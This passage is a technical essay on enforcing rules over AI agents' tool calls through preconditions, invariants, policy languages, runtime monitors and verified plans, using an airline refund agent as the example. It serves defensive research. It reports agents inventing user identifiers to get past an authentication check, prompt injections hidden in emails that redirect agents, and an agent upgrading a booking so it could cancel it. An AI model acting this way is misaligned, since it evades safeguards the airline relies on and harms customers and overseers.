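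Refinement types put the condition into the type itself. The payment function could accept only an amount v with 0 < v ≤ `booking.price`, and the compiler would reject any program that might pass it something else. A model's call arrives at runtime, so the code still has to test the amount once. The compiler proves that no path through the airline's code reaches the payment function without that test. This protects against a programmer forgetting the check, but that part of the system must be written in a language few developers know.

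The last remedy keeps the schema and rebuilds it for each conversation. Once the customer has logged in, the program can look up her bookings and write them into the tool definition:

```json
"anyOf": [
  { "properties": { "booking_id":   { "const": "BK4471" },
                    "amount_cents": { "maximum": 30000 } } },
  { "properties": { "booking_id":   { "const": "BK5120" },
                    "amount_cents": { "maximum": 8900 } } }
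]
```

This turns a rule about the airline's records into a rule about constants, which JSON Schema handles well. When the booking numbers are an enumeration, constrained decoding prevents the model from naming another customer's booking. The amounts are less secure. Claude's strict mode doesn't support `maximum`, so the gate has to enforce it there, and on any model the figures are out of date as soon as someone else makes a partial refund.

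Run-time enumerations have drawbacks too. Claude's API compiles a grammar for each new schema, which delays the first request that uses it, and a schema listing one customer's bookings is new every time. The API also keeps schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use. They are stored separately from the conversation, without the protection that messages receive, so Anthropic forbids health data in enumerated values. OpenAI's limit of 1,000 values is enough for a customer's bookings but not for an airline's. As with the refund reasons, the list needs a value for "none of these", or the model will pick a booking the customer didn't mean.

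A schema can express only some of the conventions a caller has to know. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a tool that creates support tickets. The tool's schema doesn't specify how to write the due date, what a user's ID looks like, when to include contact details or how the escalation level relates to the ticket's priority. A stricter schema could specify the date and ID formats, and conditionals could tie escalation to priority, but deciding when contact details are worth including takes judgement.

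Anthropic attaches sample calls to the tool definition. It reports that they raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90% in an internal test, but it published neither the tasks nor the number of trials, so the size of the gain on another company's tools is unknown. Some gain is plausible, because three sample tickets show the date and ID formats at a glance. Samples also take up tokens in the definition, and Anthropic suggests one to five per tool, only where the schema leaves the correct usage unclear. Sample calls influence what the model writes, but a gate can't refuse a call for failing to resemble them.

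## Preconditions and invariants checked before each call

No fixed schema can express the airline's refund limit, but a gate that can read the airline's records can enforce it as a precondition, a condition that must be true before a tool may run. A postcondition must be true after the tool has run. A tool's preconditions and postconditions together form its contract. The idea comes from Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969 as a method for proving facts about programs. In its notation, {P} t {Q} means that if P is true when t starts, Q is true when t finishes.

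For `issue_refund`, let A be the price paid for a booking, R the total refunded so far and a the new refund, all in cents. The contract is:

- P: a > 0 and R + a ≤ A.
- Q: R has grown by a, and A has not changed.

Suppose the customer who paid $300 for BK4471 asks for $120 back. The total refunded would be $120, so the refund goes through. A second refund of $150 brings the total to $270 and also goes through. A third refund of $50 would bring the total to $320, so the gate blocks it, although it is the smallest of the three. The condition a > 0 prevents a "refund" of −$100, which would lower the recorded total and allow an overpayment later.

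The airline wants R ≤ A to be true at all times. A statement that must stay true after every action is an invariant, and the airline can prove this one by induction:

1. It holds at the start, because R is 0 when the customer pays for the booking.
2. If it holds before a call, it holds after the call. A blocked call changes nothing. If `issue_refund` runs, the gate has already checked that R + a ≤ A, and by the postcondition R + a is the new total. The other four tools change neither R nor A.

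The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls. The proof does not depend on why the model made a call, so it also covers a model that misreads the request, follows instructions hidden in an email or tries to overpay on purpose. For any invariant I, the airline has to show {I and P} t {I} for every tool t, where P is that tool's precondition. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sketches the same proof for a system that gives every tool a contract.

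### What the proof takes for granted

The airline must trust its own systems, though not the model, to check every change to R or A (premise 1), including refunds that a clerk makes by phone and changes made by tools added later. Suppose the airline adds a tool, `change_fare`, that moves passengers to cheaper flights and lowers A. If a customer who has already been refunded $270 on a $300 booking moves to a $200 fare, refunds exceed the price without any call to the refund tool. `change_fare` therefore needs its own precondition that the new fare is at least R.

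The tool's code also has to satisfy its postcondition. If `issue_refund` sends the payment again after a network timeout, it can pay $240 but record $120. The call was correct, but the gate approved it using a proof that relied on a false postcondition. The airline can at least test this code in the ordinary way, since it is far more predictable than a model.

Finally, the record must be accurate, and the model must not be able to write to it. Sah (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, tested two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail customer service. The agents rarely finished a task safely, mainly because the models invented user identifiers to get past a mandatory authentication step. A precondition such as "the customer has identified herself" gives no protection if the model supplies the evidence. The airline's gate should take the customer's identity from the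 login session, never from an argument in the call.

### Two refunds at once

The proof also assumes that the precondition is still true when the tool runs. Suppose the same customer is chatting with one agent on the website and another in the app, and each tries to refund $200 on a booking with no refunds so far:

1. The first agent's gate reads a total of $0.
2. The second agent's gate reads a total of $0.
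3. Both gates calculate that $200 is at most $300, and both approve.
4. Both tools pay, and the total is $400.

One agent can cause the same failure if its model requests two refunds in one turn and the program runs them in parallel. Each check was right about the total it read, but the total changed between the check and the payment. To prevent this, the airline has to make the check and the action atomic, so that no other operation can come between them. A database can do that in one statement:

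```sql
UPDATE bookings
SET refunded_cents = refunded_cents + 20000
WHERE booking_id = 'BK4471'
  AND refunded_cents + 20000 <= paid_cents;
```

The database locks the row during each update, so the second update waits for the first. When it runs, the total is already 20,000 cents, and it changes nothing because another 20,000 would exceed the 30,000 limit. The program sends money only if its update changed a row. Because it records the refund before paying it, a crash between the two steps leaves the customer without the refund, which staff can correct. If a payment times out, the amount should stay in the total until someone finds out whether the money was sent.

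Security engineers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents that check something with one tool and act on it with another. It uses GPT-4o to identify vulnerable pairs of tools, then replaces each pair with a fused tool at run time. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, fused tools, rewritten prompts and monitoring together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Fusing removes the seconds the model spends between the two calls, but two copies of the fused tool can still race each other unless the code inside takes a lock. The airline can lock its own bookings table, but a shopping agent can't lock prices on other companies' websites.

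### Ways of writing the rules

The simplest way to write a precondition is a hand-written validator, such as the SQL above. Several languages have also been designed for writing preconditions. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule triggers before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family and, if so, prompts the user to confirm. Other enforcements stop the run, carry out a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

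ToolGate keeps a typed record of verified facts, called the symbolic state. It checks a tool's precondition against that record before the call, then checks the result against the tool's postcondition before adding it to the record. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a privilege policy, a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to the user's own account.

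Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a general language for deciding who may do what in an application. The refund rule in Cedar could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  resource.refunded_cents + context.amount_cents <= resource.paid_cents
};
```

| Rules written as | A condition can use | A call that no rule covers | Can software compare two versions? |
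|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written validators | Anything the code can look up | Usually runs | Not in general |
| AgentSpec rules | The request, the run so far and whatever a Python function computes | Runs | Not in general |
| ToolGate contracts | The tracked record and the tool's result | Does not arise, as every tool has a contract | No method described |
| Progent policies | The call's arguments | Blocked | Yes |
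| Cedar policies | The request and data from the application | Blocked | Yes |

The third column matters most when the airline adds a tool. AgentSpec lets agents use the new tool freely until someone writes a rule for it, while Progent and Cedar block it until someone allows it. With Progent or Cedar, a forgotten rule therefore leaves some work undone instead of causing the airline to lose money.

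Progent compares versions of a policy with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. A language model drafts the policy from the user's task and proposes updates as the agent learns more. The solver checks whether each update would allow any call that the current policy doesn't, the same test as for two versions of a schema. If so, the update needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

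This guarantee is weaker than the refund invariant because the solver stops permissions from growing without approval but doesn't make them shrink before the next refund. Progent's conditions can't look up R, so the limit has to be a number in the policy. The model could set it to 30,000 cents after reading the booking and lower it to 18,000 after a $120 refund. Both updates would pass automatically if the original limit was above 30,000 cents. But nothing makes the model propose the second update, and without it the agent can refund another $300.

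Shi and colleagues consider languages like Cedar unsuited to agents because an agent's needs change as it works. This objection is fair for a general assistant, whose permissions depend on what the user wants today, but it matters less for the airline, which applies the same rule to different booking data. Cedar has no loops, so a solver can check before deployment that no values of R, A and a satisfy the policy and still leave refunds above the price. This automates part of the induction step for every booking. Cedar relies on the numbers that the application gives it, so the airline still needs the database lock.

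### What the tests found

Tests of these systems measure different things, and none includes a full count of false blocks, which are harmless calls that a gate stops.

Wang and colleagues tested safety rules on code from an agent given 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. They had written the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of those risks. The rules flagged 333 of 364 programs (91%), excluding two kinds of flaw that the agent's code did not contain. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. All the instructions were meant to be risky, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary work could be quite different.

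The second test is more informative about the rules' drawbacks because it includes safe tasks. With the rules on, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, down from as many as 79% in some categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it would otherwise have finished. The checks took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a typical run took 10 to 25 seconds.

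Liu and colleagues measured task success instead of safety. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to working MCP servers, GPT-5.2 with ToolGate averaged 57.0% success, compared with 51.5% for the best competing method. ToolGate's average fell to 52.5% without preconditions, 46.2% without postconditions, and 37.6% without any contracts. The comparison with the competing method rests on few tasks. In one group of 33, ToolGate's lead of 45% to 39% amounts to two tasks. The drop without contracts is much larger and also appears with a second model, so the contracts probably help.

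The contracts rejected 29.4% of all calls on this benchmark. The most common problem, found in 8.4% of calls, was a value the model had made up, such as a file identifier. Another 6.3% returned nothing useful although the service reported success. The researchers don't say how many rejections were mistaken, but they include one in their examples. A user asks about the weather in New York, and the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny. The program discards this answer and calls another weather service because the postcondition also requires humidity.

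That mistake adds one extra call, but the same design would be dangerous for a refund. When a postcondition fails, ToolGate leaves its record unchanged and tries another tool. If `issue_refund` paid $200 but returned a badly formatted receipt, the record would still show zero refunded, and the next attempt could pay again. The proof in *ToolGate* is about the record, so it applies to the customer's money only while the record matches what was paid. A tool that changes the world needs its decisive check before it runs, and a failed postcondition should stop further refunds until someone has investigated.

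Shi and colleagues tested Progent against attackers who hide instructions in emails, web pages and other data that an agent reads. On the AgentDojo benchmark, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, the attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion to imitate a careless user. Task completion stayed about the same, but they didn't count the legitimate calls that Progent blocked.

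A false block does less harm if the agent recovers from it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which studies deterministic checks on actions such as shell commands, accepts some refusals of valid actions because an agent can recover from a refusal but not from an error that nobody notices. Sah found that agents recovered from at most 21% of blocks on the simpler tasks and almost none on the complex retail tasks. Stronger models probably recover more often. The airline can help by returning a useful error, such as "at most $30 remains refundable on this booking", and by passing the conversation to a clerk after a second block.

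### When the rule is wrong

A proof that refunds never exceed the price doesn't show that the price is the right limit. The airline may also owe compensation for a long delay, and a correctly implemented gate would block it. A missing rule can allow payments that should be blocked. The refund contract has no condition on the status of the booking, so a passenger who has already flown can still get a full refund. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make errors when they write policies by hand. Progent's type checker helps with some errors, but it would accept a limit of 300,000 cents where the author meant 30,000.

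This objection is right, but it applies to any way of controlling an agent, including written instructions to the model. An explicit rule has the advantage that people can read and test it. The airline could run the refund rule over last year's refunds and review each one it would have blocked. When staff find a mistake, they correct one line, and the fix applies to every later call.

Having a model draft the rules takes less work but doesn't make them more reliable. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write rules for the household robot. About 96% of what these rules blocked was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. When the model was told to prevent unsafe pouring, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Another rule didn't stop the robot from putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. For the coding agent, the drafted rules protected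 the sensitive files in the examples but missed similar ones. A syntax check doesn't find such errors. In the translation benchmark behind the 24.8% figure reported by Dantas and colleagues, 96.1% of GPT-4o's output was well formed.

Someone who knows the domain has to review drafted rules, looking mainly for places where they're too broad or too narrow. Progent's solver reduces the reading, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients. A tired employee who clicks "approve" without checking is closer to the automatic setting, where 1.0% of attacks succeeded.

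### Harms that a condition can state

Premise 3 requires that conditions on calls and state can express the harms that matter. For the airline, some harms are easy to express this way and others can't be expressed this way at all.

| Harm | Condition that a gate can check |
|---|---|
| Refunds exceed the price | R + a ≤ A |
| The agent cancels a stranger's booking | The booking belongs to the logged-in customer |
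| The agent refunds a flight that the customer took | The booking's status is not "flown" |
| A customer invents an illness to get a refund | Only a substitute, such as a clerk's approval of a doctor's note |
| The agent steers a customer to a worse flight | None, if both flights meet her request |
| The agent gives more goodwill payments to customers who write fluently | None on a single call |

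The gate can check for the first three harms using the airline's own records. It can check some rules on the order of calls the same way, if the program records each completed step. The records don't show whether the illness was invented, so in that case the gate can check only that someone looked at the evidence.

Steering a customer to a worse flight is harder to block because the harmful call looks just like a good one. Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope and exclude from their tests two AgentDojo tasks in which injected text leads the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information could falsify it, and that a person couldn't tell the difference either. Excluding the tasks is reasonable for their tests, but a customer who ends up in the wrong hotel has still lost money, and no rule on the booking call would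 have prevented it.

People also disagree about what the rule for goodwill payments should be. One manager may want equal payments for equal delays, and another may want to pay more to customers who suffered more. Wang and colleagues argue that rules should vary by organisation. In their example, an agent that adjusts medication doses by itself is unsafe in a hospital but acceptable in a research lab. This answers part of the objection, because the airline needs only a rule that its own managers accept. If they can't agree on one, the gate can still cap payments, for example at $50 per customer and $5,000 per day, which limits the loss from unfair payments without defining a fair one.

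## Checking one call at a time versus checking the whole plan

A person can read a catalogue of 20 tools in a few minutes, but an agent that makes ten calls from it can produce 20¹⁰ different sequences, about 10 trillion, even ignoring the arguments. The airline's five tools allow 9,765,625 sequences of ten calls. So even when the list of operations is short and fixed, nobody can review all the possible behaviours one by one.

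The refund invariant avoids this problem because we can prove it by checking each tool once and showing that no call can break the limit, whatever came before. But some harms appear only across several calls. Suppose the customer with booking BK4471 asks the agent to cancel the booking and return her $300. The gate allows the cancellation because the booking is hers, then blocks the refund because her fare was non-refundable. Both decisions follow the airline's rules, but together they leave her without a flight or her money.

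Software can catch more of these problems if it has more to go on than the current call:

| Check | What it uses | A rule it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on a single call | The call and the airline's current records | The booking belongs to the logged-in customer |
| Monitor that remembers the trace | The call and every earlier call in the run | The agent sends nothing after it has opened a medical file |
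| Analysis of a plan | Every path the plan allows, before any call runs | No path cancels a booking and then fails to refund it |

A monitor often needs to remember very little. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) gives the example of a program that must not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in the state "no file read", moves to "file read" at the first read, and then refuses every send. It needs only one bit of memory, however long the run. Similarly, the refunded total R summarises all earlier refunds in one number, which the airline's database already stores.

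### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only stop the program. He treated a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

1. Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone. Such a rule is a trace property.
2. If a run has already broken the rule, no continuation can repair it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor has to judge the run so far as if it were complete.
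3. Any run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to step in.

Rules that meet all three are safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that breaks P has a finite beginning such that every run with the same beginning also breaks P. "Refunds never exceed the price" is a safety property because a later call can't change the fact that the airline once overpaid.

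Suppose the airline lets the agent open and close support tickets, and requires that every opened ticket is eventually closed. A run that contains only `open_ticket` breaks this rule, but the run `open_ticket`, `close_ticket` satisfies it, so the rule fails the second condition. A monitor that can only stop the agent must either allow or block the `open_ticket` call. If it allows the call, the agent may finish without closing the ticket. If it blocks the call, it also blocks the runs in which the agent would have closed the ticket. The ticket rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

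A deadline turns an open-ended promise into a safety property. "Every ticket is closed within 24 hours" is a safety property because nothing that happens in hour 25 can repair a breach. Schneider makes the same point about a maximum waiting time for access to a shared resource. But he also notes that no monitor can enforce every safety property. A monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce the ticket deadline, because stopping the agent when the 24 hours run out doesn't close the ticket.

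Monitors can enforce more rules if they can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that such monitors can enforce some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness. A gate could, for example, hold back `open_ticket` until the agent also asks to close the ticket, and then run both calls. This is rarely practical, because the agent usually needs the ticket number before it can do the work that the ticket is for. Inserting an action is easier. When a run ends, ordinary software can pass every open ticket to a clerk. This doesn't depend on the model and works even if the agent has crashed.

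Other rules fail the first condition. Whether a message reveals that a customer is ill depends on whether the agent would have written the same message if she were well, and the monitor cannot observe that other run. It can enforce only a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent reads her medical file. A stricter rule is always available, because removing runs never breaks a safety property, but it also blocks harmless runs.

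### Proving a plan before it runs

Schneider's limits apply to software that sees only the steps a program has taken. Compilers and theorem provers can do more because they work from the program's text, which describes runs that have not happened yet. An agent can provide such a text if its model writes a plan before making any calls.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans in this way. For each domain, a language model drafts contracts for the tools and rules about sequences of calls, and a person corrects them. For each request, a model then writes a plan in a small Python-like language. The plan is a guarded transition system, a graph in which each node is a stage of the work and each arrow carries at most one action, usually a tool call. The agent may follow an arrow only if the data collected so far meet the arrow's condition, called a guard.

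He and colleagues illustrate this with a request to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules matter here: the agent must first confirm that the passenger has not flown any of the flights, and the booking must be at most 24 hours old. The model writes this plan:

1. `LOOKUP` retrieves the reservation.
2. `CHECK_AGE` calculates the hours since booking.
3. `CHECK_RULES` goes to `DO_CANCEL` if the result is 24 or less, and otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED`.
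4. `DO_CANCEL` cancels the reservation and goes to `DONE`.

The plan never checks whether the passenger has already flown, so someone who booked at eight in the morning and flew at noon could still cancel that evening.

To find the error, Soteria calculates a symbolic state for each stage, which is a formula describing everything that could be true when the agent gets there. If a stage has formula Σ and an outgoing arrow has guard g, the formula at the next stage is Σ ∧ g, plus the postcondition of the tool on that arrow. If several arrows lead to the same stage, Soteria joins their formulas with "or". At `DO_CANCEL`, the formula holds when the lookup and the time calculation kept their contracts and the booking is at most 24 hours old. The same formula covers a booking made an hour ago and one made 23 hours ago.

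Soteria then passes three kinds of condition to Dafny, a program verifier that tries to prove them:

- **Contracts.** Wherever the plan calls a tool, Σ ∧ g must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** The agent must be able to reach every stage, and at least one guard must hold there. A plan with guards for "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" would fail, because a booking exactly 24 hours old would have nowhere to go.
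- **Policy.** Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls along each path, with their order, arguments and results. The airline's rules must hold for that log wherever the plan can end.

The cancellation plan fails the policy check. The rule requires every cancellation in the log to follow a flown-status check that returned "true" for the same reservation. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` satisfies the rule because it logs no cancellation, but the path to `DONE` logs one without the check. Soteria returns the failed rule to the model, which tries again, up to eight times. To pass, the plan must both add the missing call and branch on its result, because otherwise Dafny can't prove that the check returned "true" before the cancellation.

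All this happens before any tool runs. The agent then works through the plan while a run-time monitor checks each call against the trace. If the agent tries to cancel without the flown-status check, the monitor blocks the cancellation and reports the missing call to the agent.

Soteria normally lets the agent depart from its plan as long as it breaks no rule, but a strict mode allows only the plan's next step. Suppose the customer also asks the agent to look up reservation RES456. If the agent tries this when it reaches `DO_CANCEL`, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup, while the normal mode allows it.

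### Checking a plan as a finite-state model

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, a system in which one model writes a plan in restricted Python from trusted instructions, and an interpreter runs the plan while tracking where each value came from. Each plan is already a program, and CaMeLoT checks it before the interpreter starts.

It translates the program into a finite-state model with roughly one state for each point in the program. Each state records which tool the plan calls there, which tools it has already called, and whether any argument comes from an untrusted source. A model checker called nuXmv then tests the rules on every path through the model. The rules are in a temporal logic, a language for statements about time. `AG` means "in every state on every path", and `AF` means "on every path, sooner or later". For a security team that handles incidents,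 the ticket rule becomes:

```
AG(call_create_incident_ticket ->
   AF(call_resolve_incident | call_escalate_to_ir_team))
```

Once a plan creates a ticket, every path from that point must resolve or escalate it. If a plan breaks this rule, nuXmv returns a path that violates it, and CaMeLoT turns that path into feedback the model can use to repair the plan.

The liveness rule that a stop-only monitor couldn't enforce can now be checked, because the plan contains every way the run is supposed to end. The check covers only the plan, though. If the program crashes after creating the ticket, the ticket stays open, so the airline would still need the clean-up that passes open tickets to a clerk.

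CaMeLoT lets the model checker leave a loop after any number of passes and take either branch of a condition, because it does not compute loop counts or branch outcomes. The finite-state model therefore contains every real path and some impossible ones, which can cause false alarms but not missed violations for rules about what must never happen. For example, a plan might ask for approval if a machine is a server, and later isolate the machine if it is a server. No real run isolates a server without approval, but the model includes a path that skips the first branch and takes the second, so CaMeLoT would reject the plan. For a liveness rule, the checker also has to assume that loops end, since otherwise one path loops forever and never closes the ticket.

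Ignoring the conditions also limits what the rules can express. CaMeLoT can require that a plan call the flown-status check before it cancels, but not that the check return "true". Soteria can require both because its formulas track results.

#### CaMeLoT's tests

Nikolaou and colleagues first ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to write the plans. Both systems allowed the plan and completed the task in 42 cases, and both blocked the plan in 17. In 22 cases, neither system blocked the plan, but the plan did not do what the user wanted. Of the remaining 16 plans, CaMeLoT alone allowed 9 and CaMeL alone allowed 7.

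CaMeLoT blocked 24 harmless requests, about a quarter of the total. This somewhat overstates the problem, because plan repair was switched off except for unsupported code. But CaMeLoT is meant to run in front of CaMeL, so a plan has to pass both. With both in place and no repair, only 42 of the 97 tasks would have succeeded.

The second experiment used a security team's workflow, with seven rules and one safe plan. The researchers edited the plan by hand to make seven unsafe versions, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison mainly confirms that CaMeLoT's checker works. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that Claude wrote in response to misleading requests, such as an instruction to skip approval because time was short. Four plans are too few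 to show how often agents write unsafe plans in normal use.

The third experiment had a model extract rules from the user's request, so that CaMeLoT could check whether the plan does what the user asked. The model fills in one of ten typed forms, such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code checks the tool names and writes the temporal logic formula. When models wrote the formulas directly, GPT-4.1 nano produced entirely valid ones for only 12 of the 97 tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 96. With the typed forms, Haiku's output was valid for all 97.

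Like tool calls, extracted rules can be valid in form but wrong in content. The rules named exactly the right actions for 85 tasks, or 88 if conditional actions count as correct. For the other nine, CaMeLoT would have checked the plan against rules that misstated what the user wanted.

### Why plan languages have to be restricted

Both systems limit what a plan can contain, and some limit is unavoidable. If a plan could run any program, it could search for a number with some unusual property and cancel a booking if it found one. To determine whether the plan ever cancels the booking, a checker would have to determine whether the search ever succeeds. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can answer such questions for every program. Ligatti and colleagues cite a later result by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett, who showed that analysing programs in advance can enforce exactly those rules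 that an algorithm can decide.

Soteria rules out loops by rejecting any plan that returns to an earlier stage, so every plan has a finite number of paths. It has a separate construct for applying one action to each item in a list. CaMeLoT allows loops but discards most information about values, which leaves a finite number of states.

Soteria's proofs can still fail to finish, because its rules combine arithmetic with statements about every call in the log. Soteria gives Dafny ten seconds per stage. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria proceeds with the plan that came closest, warns the agent about the rules it couldn't verify, and relies on the monitor to enforce them.

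Shorter plans are easier to prove. Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellation, each with its own contract, so the proof of a larger plan can use the contract instead of the steps inside. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 planning attempts with the library and 38 of 60 without it.

### Testing the claim of zero violations

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, both with a simulated customer, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark, while the alternatives avoided violations on at most 93% of tasks. On the retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded 90.4% of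 the time, compared with 46.5% for the best alternative, the same model with no guardrail.

The researchers also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
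| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans prevented only three violations for each model, and the monitor prevented the rest. This is probably because the agent could depart from its plan, so a proof about the plan didn't guarantee what the agent would do. CaMeL avoids this problem because its interpreter executes the plan itself.

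The monitor also raised the success rate, whereas Sah found that agents rarely recover from a block. The difference may arise because many of Soteria's rules require a lookup before a change. When the monitor blocks an agent for skipping a lookup, it names the missing call, and the agent can make that call and try again. An agent blocked for requesting too large a refund cannot fix the problem this way.

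The table has no row for the monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, for which the researchers translated the same rules into its format. Over five runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in these runs instead of eight, which probably lowered its score. AgentSpec still let through an average of 4.4 violations per run. With this model, Soteria was clearly better at following the rules, but any advantage in completing tasks was small.

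Much of the large gain on the retail tasks seems to have come from making the agent act. Without a guardrail, Opus 4.6 made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it transferred 23 customers to a person, one of them after 11 lookups for an exchange. With Soteria's plans, it made the change every time. The models ran at low reasoning effort, so a higher setting might have led the agent to act more often even without a plan.

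#### Who wrote the rules

The researchers scored violations against the same 98 rules that the monitor enforces, so a monitor without bugs would always score zero. The score therefore shows that the monitor works but not that the rules are right. He and colleagues also corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. An airline should do the same, but it means that the rules were not final before the test. A stronger test would score the agents against rules that someone else had written from the same policy.

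The published rules have gaps. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight was cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay a family of four $400 for a delay, instead of $200, without violating the rules.

Another gap involves sequences of calls that are each allowed. The policy lets customers cancel business-class bookings at any time before they fly. In one run without a guardrail, the agent upgraded a customer to business class and then cancelled her reservation. He et al. describe this as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But none of the 24 published airline rules forbids an agent from upgrading the booking, looking it up again, checking that she hasn't flown and then cancelling. The benchmark gave the run full marks because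 the final database matched the expected one, so its designers may have considered the upgrade acceptable. If the airline wants to forbid this, the monitor needs another rule about the trace, such as one that stops the agent from cancelling a booking it upgraded in the same conversation.

Some rules would be simpler as preconditions. In the published list, 20 of the 33 retail rules require only that the agent made some lookup earlier. The airline's flown-status rule also requires the lookup to return a particular answer, but a gate with access to the booking records could read the status itself when the cancellation arrives. The agent would then need one fewer call, and less time would pass between the check and the cancellation. A rule about the trace is more useful when the gate can't read the fact from any record, or when the order of events matters.

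On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the number of tasks Opus 4.6 completed but increased the number it completed without a violation, so whether it helped depends on how much the rules matter. With no guardrail, the model completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2%), but only 5 (11.6%) without a violation. With Soteria it completed 8 (18.6%), all without violations. Many of the rules are about procedure, such as requiring the agent to list a directory before it writes a file and read the file back afterwards. Listing the directory can prevent real damage, since an agent that doesn't look first may overwrite a file that someone needs. But if a file is correct, a user is unlikely to mind that the agent never read it back. The results don't separate violations that caused harm from those that didn't.

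### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A whole plan can be checked only if it is complete enough to analyse. Dantas and colleagues found that 15 of the 38 studies in their review check agents before execution, and that most of these need a finite workflow specified in advance. An agent in customer service rarely has such a workflow, because it doesn't know what the customer will ask for next.

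Soteria deals with this by writing a new plan after every message from the customer, which raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 to about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 compared with $0.97. Replanning also means that each proof covers only the steps before the customer's next message. Suppose the agent opens a ticket for a damaged suitcase and asks the customer for a photo. The current plan can't guarantee that the agent will close the ticket, because that depends on the customer's reply. The monitor has to track that duty instead, and it can check for unfinished duties only when the agent signals that the task is complete.

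The same thing can happen without a new message from the customer. Suppose she writes, "Find the email from my travel agent and do what it says." Nobody can tell whether the next step is a cancellation, a refund or a change of name until the agent has read the email. The plan can include a branch for each possibility, but the number grows quickly. If any of 20 tools could come next, the plan needs 20 branches for one open step, 400 for two and, once again, 10 trillion for ten. Soteria lets a plan leave some judgements, such as choosing flights with enough seats, to a model, and checks the answer against a stated condition. This helps when the plan leaves open which value to use, but the plan still has to specify which tools can follow.

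The agent could instead read the email and then write a new plan. Soteria or CaMeLoT could verify that plan too, but the email's author would have influenced it. If the email asks for something harmful that no rule forbids, the plan passes. To prevent this, CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan, so it struggles with requests like this one.

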